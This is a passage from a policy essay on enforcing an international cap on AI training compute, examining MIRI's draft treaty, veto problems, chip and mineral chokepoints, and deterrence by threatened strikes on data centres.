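| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 0.07 |

After about two and a half years, then, inspectors would have to keep track of every H100. After a little over four years, the ban on training would have to start at 10²² FLOP, where MIRI's draft at first requires only a report and approval. Harack and colleagues add that the most powerful consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so the register would eventually have to include gaming computers.

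MIRI's restrictions on research are meant to slow algorithmic progress. If they cut it to 30 per cent a year, the 16-chip threshold would take more than ten years to fall to one chip. But inspectors can't count ideas as they count chips, and a researcher could still develop new ones with only a notebook.

One critic of Plan A raised the same problem in an online discussion of *AI 2040*, arguing that limits on giant clusters would fail if researchers remained free to publish a method efficient enough for modest hardware. Another commenter replied that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If that is right, many of the improvements would help a 16-chip laboratory much less than the threefold figure suggests, and the threshold could fall more slowly. Nobody has measured this well enough to write a timetable into a treaty.

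Baker and colleagues doubt that governments can hold a fixed limit indefinitely. They would use verification to watch the most advanced systems and gain time to prepare defences before those systems' abilities spread. This is a reasonable aim for dangers such as AI-assisted hacking, where better defences exist. Gaining time helps much less if MIRI is right that a single superintelligence anywhere could be fatal.

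A falling threshold would also change who gets inspected. If inspectors monitor only clusters of 100,000 chips or more, they will spend most of their time in the United States and some in China. At a threshold of 16 chips they will also visit universities in São Paulo and Jakarta, and at one chip they will need to know about small businesses and private homes in every country. Brazil might sign a treaty expecting inspectors to visit mainly American companies and find three years later that most inspections take place outside the United States. To prevent that, the treaty could require a vote of all its parties before the threshold falls below 16 chips, but each year without a reduction would make the cap less safe.

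## Who could enforce a cap against the states that control chip supply

Most plans for a compute cap rely heavily on withholding chips, a penalty that works only against importers. The United States could stop selling chips to Brazil if a Brazilian laboratory broke the cap, but nobody would expect it to cut off American companies if an American laboratory did the same.

The export rule of November 2026 is a small example of a supplier state's power over a buyer. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, describes how data centres in Malaysia became a key source of computing power for China's leading AI companies, mostly through a system that the US government had chosen. When Washington changed its mind, it required licences for chips bound for Malaysia. The Malaysian government had no comparable way to penalise Washington.

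### An accusation against the United States

MIRI's draft treaty has unusually detailed rules for disputes. Suppose Brazil suspects that a company in Texas is training a model above the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the case would go like this:

1. Brazil notifies the United States, the head of the treaty's technical body, and the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. Washington has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain.
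2. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, Brazil can ask the Council to step in and can request a challenge inspection. The Council may have the technical body gather documents and hold closed sessions with experts.
3. If the Council approves an inspection, Washington must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, foreign officials may watch it and search people and vehicles that leave.
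4. If the Council finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, make the United States give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by hackers and military strikes.

Five days is half the maximum that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for a similar reply, and Scher and colleagues think even five may be too long. A cluster that can exceed the cap in seven hours could do so seventeen times in five days. Searching cars at the gate also wouldn't stop anyone from sending a finished model out over a cable.

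The voting rule is a bigger problem than the delay. The Council needs consensus for "all proactive" decisions. The draft expressly applies this to challenge inspections and has no separate rule for findings, so the natural reading is that findings need consensus too. MIRI's own summary also describes the Council as working by unanimous consensus. The draft doesn't require an accused member to abstain, so Washington could block the inspection and, if the evidence came out some other way, the finding and the sanctions. Lawyers might argue that a finding responds to a complaint and so isn't "proactive", but then the draft would have no voting rule for findings at all.

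Brazil, if somebody accused it, would have no vote.

MIRI modelled its challenge inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which is much better at preventing an accused state from blocking an inspection. Under the convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

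Scher and colleagues rely more on the Council's two founders, the United States and China, to restrain each other than on the Council to restrain them. Each would watch the other with its own intelligence services, much as Washington and Moscow did under the missile treaties. Any party with credible evidence of a violation may also take Protective Actions without a vote. Except in emergencies, it should first try milder measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The Council reviews each Protective Action afterwards, but a Council member that had ordered a strike could veto a finding against itself.

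This right is of little use to Brazil, which is not going to use force against the United States. Smaller states would use sanctions instead. Under the draft, parties promise not to retaliate against proper Protective Actions, but trade restrictions count as something a party tries before taking one. Read literally, the promise would stop the United States from retaliating against a carefully limited Chinese air strike on a data centre but not against a Dutch ban on exports of lithography machines. Negotiators could fix this by extending the promise to sanctions.

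### Twelve months' notice

An accused state could also leave if it decided that "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests. During the one-year notice period, the United States would have to disable or send abroad nearly all of its roughly 12 million H100-equivalents, but it would keep its veto on the Council. After the United States left, China would be the only founding member on the Council, and the draft makes no provision for that.

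A state that leaves the agreement would still be open to Protective Actions. These might deter a small country but are less likely to deter one with thousands of nuclear weapons. Even North Korea was hard to punish. In January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect the next day, although the treaty requires three months' notice. It tested a bomb in 2006, and UN sanctions have not made it give up its weapons. Scher and colleagues concede that the consequences it faced were not enough.

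The paper mentions some stronger options that were left out of the draft. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's clusters that would permanently shut down the chips. Factories could also build new chips that stop working unless several parties keep renewing their licences. If Brazil and the Netherlands were among those parties, Washington would need their continuing consent to run its own data centres. Other states could then enforce a cap against a supplier, so Washington would probably refuse. The millions of chips already installed have no such licence locks.

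### The veto at the United Nations

The United States and China could each block enforcement through the UN Security Council, because both are permanent members with a veto. In 1986, the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply with a judgment of the International Court of Justice in favour of Nicaragua. In February 2022, 11 of the 15 members voted for a resolution deploring Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but Russia vetoed it.

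The UN Charter is slightly stricter than MIRI's draft because it requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Security Council votes on peaceful settlement, though not from votes on sanctions or force.

Other governments can punish a state even when it vetoes action in the UN Security Council. After Russia's veto, the General Assembly condemned the invasion of Ukraine by 141 votes to 5, and a group of governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. The veto did prevent a ruling that would have obliged every country to join in. Governments could punish an American violation of a compute cap in the same way, but many of them depend on the dollar, American cloud services or American troops.

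Negotiators could give the treaty a larger council without vetoes, as another draft does. That council could at least find the United States in violation, though other states would still have to act on the finding.

National courts might enforce part of a cap. NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the rule of law would make American companies more or less obey an AI treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its members did not meet their obligations. If so, the United States would already have an enforcer that China lacks. But American courts are better at holding companies to the law than at holding the government to a treaty. Congress can override a treaty with a later statute, and it has already let the President refuse chemical weapons inspections.

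### Comparing the kinds of pressure

States that cannot get a ruling against Washington or Beijing may still be able to impose consequences for a violation. Four kinds of pressure look plausible.

| Pressure | Who can use it | Against whom | Speed | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming training | United States, China | Each other | Hours to months | A renewed race |
| Withholding equipment, parts or minerals | Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, China | United States, and China to a lesser extent | Weeks as a threat, months or years in effect | Lost sales, retaliation |
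| Throttling chips | United States | China | Immediate for rented chips, months or years for others | Lost sales, loss of minerals |
| Attacking data centres | Mainly the United States and China | Each other | Minutes to days | Risk of war |

Speed matters because a violator might achieve breakout, which means getting past the limit before other states can respond. A training run as large as the biggest of 2025 would take about twelve days on a tenth of America's chips and about ten weeks on a tenth of China's. Other states would therefore have to act much faster against the United States than against China.

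### The threat to resume training

The simplest penalty for breaking the cap is for the other side to stop complying too. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. If they are right, each has something to lose when the other resumes training.

Suppose each government gets 3 points a year from mutual restraint, 1 from a race, and 5 from cheating while the other side holds back. Compared with mutual restraint, a government that cheats gains 2 points a year until its rival notices, and loses 2 points a year after the race resumes. If the rival notices after six months, the cheating government has gained 1 point and will lose it over the next six months. A government that looks more than a year ahead should therefore comply.

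The threat of a penalty is a weaker deterrent if six months of secret training can produce a decisive advantage, because a state that cheated would have won before the penalty began to hurt. The threat therefore depends heavily on inspectors, and it works better against dangers that build up gradually than against a sudden jump to superintelligence.

The threat is also stronger when the United States makes it. If both countries went back to training with all their chips, the United States could do about six times as much training as China, so Beijing might reasonably prefer a cap that Washington sometimes broke to no cap at all.

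A government that believes MIRI's warnings would be alarmed to carry out the threat, because doing so would help cause the disaster it fears. A limited reply, such as one training run of the same size as the violation, would be less dangerous, so the threat of it would be easier to believe, but MIRI's draft doesn't permit even this.

### States that hold a chokepoint

The United States does not control the whole supply chain. According to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), President Biden's staff knew when preparing the 2022 chip controls that they would have to make allies comply, and they negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands. In principle, those allies could restrict their own exports to the United States to enforce a cap.

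The Dutch government could stop ASML from shipping and servicing lithography machines. South Korea could withhold memory, and Taiwan could hold back finished processors. Japan makes most of the light-sensitive chemicals that the most advanced chip plants use. It also makes machines for applying them and for inspecting the patterns.

An export ban would not switch off chips that are already running. A Dutch ban would work most slowly, since chip factories could keep using the machines they have until parts wore out. Taiwan could act fastest, because new processors would stop arriving almost at once. If Taiwan sent all new chips elsewhere and the world's stock kept doubling every nine months, America's share of that stock would fall from 72 per cent to 36 per cent after nine months and 18 per cent after eighteen. This would hurt American companies badly, but by then a violator could have finished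 the forbidden training run many times.

A cap might weaken this pressure further. MIRI's draft lets the Council limit the world's yearly production of AI chips, so that new chips mostly replace old ones. If the world's stock barely grew, a state cut off from new chips would fall behind only as its existing chips wore out or became obsolete, which takes years.

The chokepoint states also depend on the United States, the country they would be punishing. ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego, and Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence. Washington has also been asking its partners for more loyalty. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*, reports on a leaked letter in which the State Department warned 35 countries that they could not belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives.

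Taiwan is not a party to the NPT but accepts inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA, and Scher and colleagues suggest something similar for AI. Taiwan might then have no formal right to complain of an American violation, even though it could restrict American chip supply faster than any other government.

When a chokepoint state acts alone, its target looks for other suppliers. In 2019, during a quarrel over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. The Koreans found substitutes, developed some of their own and kept their factories running. An American government cut off from EUV machines would certainly try to do the same, though the machines would be much harder to replace.

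#### Chinese minerals

China has had more success against Washington than any of these allies could probably expect. On 9 October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and chipmaking equipment. Three weeks later Trump and Xi agreed to a one-year truce. The Wire China reports that the restrictions forced Washington to delay a major expansion of its own export controls. This happened long before American factories ran out of metal, so export controls can sometimes win concessions well before they cause shortages.

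An analyst quoted in Domino Theory's *Why the Latest U.S.-China Trade Agreement Might Hold for Now* sees chips and rare earths as a "mutual deterrence neither side can ignore". If the United States broke a compute cap, China could threaten to cut off minerals again. But Beijing could make the same threat to escape punishment for its own violations. CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) describes how the Trump administration held back from penalising Chinese cyber-espionage for fear of upsetting the truce. Fear of retaliation may likewise lead both states to overlook many violations of a cap.

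Delaying an export rule was also a modest concession. Washington would presumably hold out longer if it thought a training run banned by the cap was about to give it a decisive lead.

### Throttling to get a deal

The United States can use its control over chip supply as leverage against China. Goldstein and Salib want it to be ready to threaten to restrict China's supply in order to obtain a mutual agreement on pacing. This is a more defensible use of chip controls than keeping a lead for its own sake, because the United States would be offering to limit itself in return. Carnegie Endowment (2024) had already identified a "strategy of leverage", which would use AI exports to win concessions, and counted promoters of international safety standards among the strategy's supporters.

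Throttling affects future purchases, so it would take months or years to weaken Chinese developers much. Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad are an exception, because a data center operator in Malaysia, for example, can cut off a customer the same day. Throttling is therefore better suited to getting China to negotiate, where there is time to wait, than to stopping a training run already under way.

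Smuggling weakens the threat to withhold chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, enough power for over a million H100s. That is well above Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000, though within its range. China has also ordered few of the chips it may legally buy, and the threat has less force against a buyer that has already decided to do without them. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that progress in AI now depends less on having the best hardware than it once did.

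Beijing might also doubt that Washington is serious about a cap. In *A Strategy of Extraction*, Bauerle Danzman (2026) recounts that in August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume sales of some AI chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. It had first asked for 20 per cent. By December it had approved sales of the stronger H200. Washington may sell access to chips again. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, Rhodium Group describes an American choice between making deals with China and strictly enforcing US controls, and considers a middle path more likely than either.

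If the threat were carried out, American companies would lose sales and might lose supplies of minerals. Michael McFaul, a former US ambassador to Russia, estimates that full economic separation from China would cost more than $1 trillion in American sales over a decade. In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* (2026), he warns that separating the semiconductor industry alone would hurt American firms and US partners, especially Taiwan.

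Even successful throttling would enforce the cap in only one direction. If China signed because it feared losing chips and the United States then broke the agreement, China could not throttle American chips in return.

### Data centres as hostages

Of the four penalties, only an attack on the data centre could stop a training run within hours, unless the chips are rented and their owner can cut off access. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a system of deterrence based on this threat, which it calls mutual assured AI malfunction. A state that bids for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Those rivals might start with spying and covert cyberattacks on the training run and escalate to missiles. The paper argues that this already describes the great powers' position fairly well, with or without a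 treaty. It recommends keeping data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

Plan A would deliberately make each country's new data centres vulnerable by putting China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. It calls this mutually assured compute destruction. The hosts would receive payments, jobs and a share of the new AI economy. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy the centres first to keep the chips out of American hands. The reverse would happen in Mongolia. The arrangement would deter violations and let the two governments undo some of the growth in computing power if something went badly wrong.

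Few countries have the means to use such threats against a superpower. Canada and Mongolia would host the data centres, but they would mainly be where the fighting began.

#### Striking first

A rival may be tempted to attack an exposed data centre before anyone has broken a rule. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) cites a war game about a race to superintelligence in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. It also considers the possibility that rivals would steal the leader's research and keep pace without attacking.

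*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that avoiding such a war is in America's own interest, because a preventive war with a near-equal would do the country extreme harm even if it had the advantage. The United States has chosen safety over advantage before. At times during the Cold War, it shaped its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable, even when this somewhat reduced its ability to win a nuclear war.

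Plan A is meant to deter pre-emption by ensuring that the attacker would lose its own exposed data centres. This deters a government only if it values them about as much as its rival does. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that Beijing might fear that a senile or unstable American president would trigger the destruction for reasons unrelated to AI.

The plan also says that a war after its deal collapsed would be no worse than a war in an ordinary AI race. That may be right about the damage, but exposed data centres could still make war more likely. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, accepts that building so many data centres makes sense only if verification and the mutual destruction are both reliable.

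#### Disputed evidence

A government would also have to decide how sure it must be that a rival is running a forbidden project before it attacks. Suppose it thinks that a rival's superintelligence would be a hundred times worse than losing its own data centres, and that an attack would certainly stop the project. It should then attack whenever it puts the chance of such a project above 1 per cent. At that threshold, 99 alarms in 100 would be false. A government that takes the danger less seriously would want much better evidence, but its rival would also be less likely to believe its threats.

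Inspectors could narrow the dispute by counting chips and FLOP, but they might not be able to show that a new training method was dangerous. Because Plan A has no decision procedure, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* asks whether governments would face "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". The essay contrasts the plan with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute system is supposed to produce different results than power alone would.

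The Plan A author who thinks even this would improve on the present was counting on open research as well as mutual vulnerability. Openness helps with part of the problem. In the scenario, companies and nonprofits around the world quickly notice a worrying Chinese result and argue about it in public, long before anyone considers force. But a secret project would not publish its results, and evidence about such a project would be the most open to dispute.

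The WTO is also a mixed example. It has had no working appeals court since 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A country that loses a case can still file an appeal, but the appeal can't be heard.

### When both leaders want a higher cap

The threats between Washington and Beijing might deter each from breaking the cap, but they don't protect Brazil if the two agree to raise it.

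The two governments already discuss AI without the rest of the world. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reports that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the presidents' September meeting. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body can propose a higher limit and the two Council members can let it stand. They can also amend the treaty by mutual agreement. Neither step would be a violation, so Brazil would have no grounds for a complaint under the dispute procedure.

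Brazil could argue that a much higher limit breaks the separate ban on developing superintelligence. But the draft presumes that training is aimed at superintelligence only when the training is unauthorised, and the two members of the Council would judge the argument. If Brazil withdrew in protest, it would have to give up its chip clusters while the United States and China kept theirs.

If the cap were raised to 10²⁶ FLOP, it could apply equally to everyone and still suit only the leaders. A country with a thousand H100s would need about eight years to complete a run of that size, while a company with 100,000 would need 29 days.

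Something similar happened to the naval limits. In 1936 Britain, France and the United States renewed the 35,000-ton limit on battleships in a treaty that Japan refused to join. Two years later, they suspected that Japan was building larger ships and could not get assurances from Tokyo, so they agreed to raise the limit to 45,000 tons. Washington and Beijing could likewise raise a compute cap in response to reports of a secret project in a third country, and the threat might be real.

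Chokepoint states have their best chance of influence over an open decision to raise the cap. Cutting off supplies is too slow to stop a secret run, but a openly raised cap leads to years of larger runs and new data centres, which need equipment and memory. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could announce before the treaty takes effect that they would stop supplying both countries if the cap rose without wider consent. Acting together would make it harder for Washington to single one out, though all four would still need American goodwill.

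Brazil and Indonesia control no chokepoint in chip supply. They could ask the four to make that promise part of the treaty and offer something in return, such as a commitment to join any sanctions. Without that promise in the treaty, they would depend on Dutch or Korean ministers deciding, during a crisis, to defend a limit on other countries' behalf.
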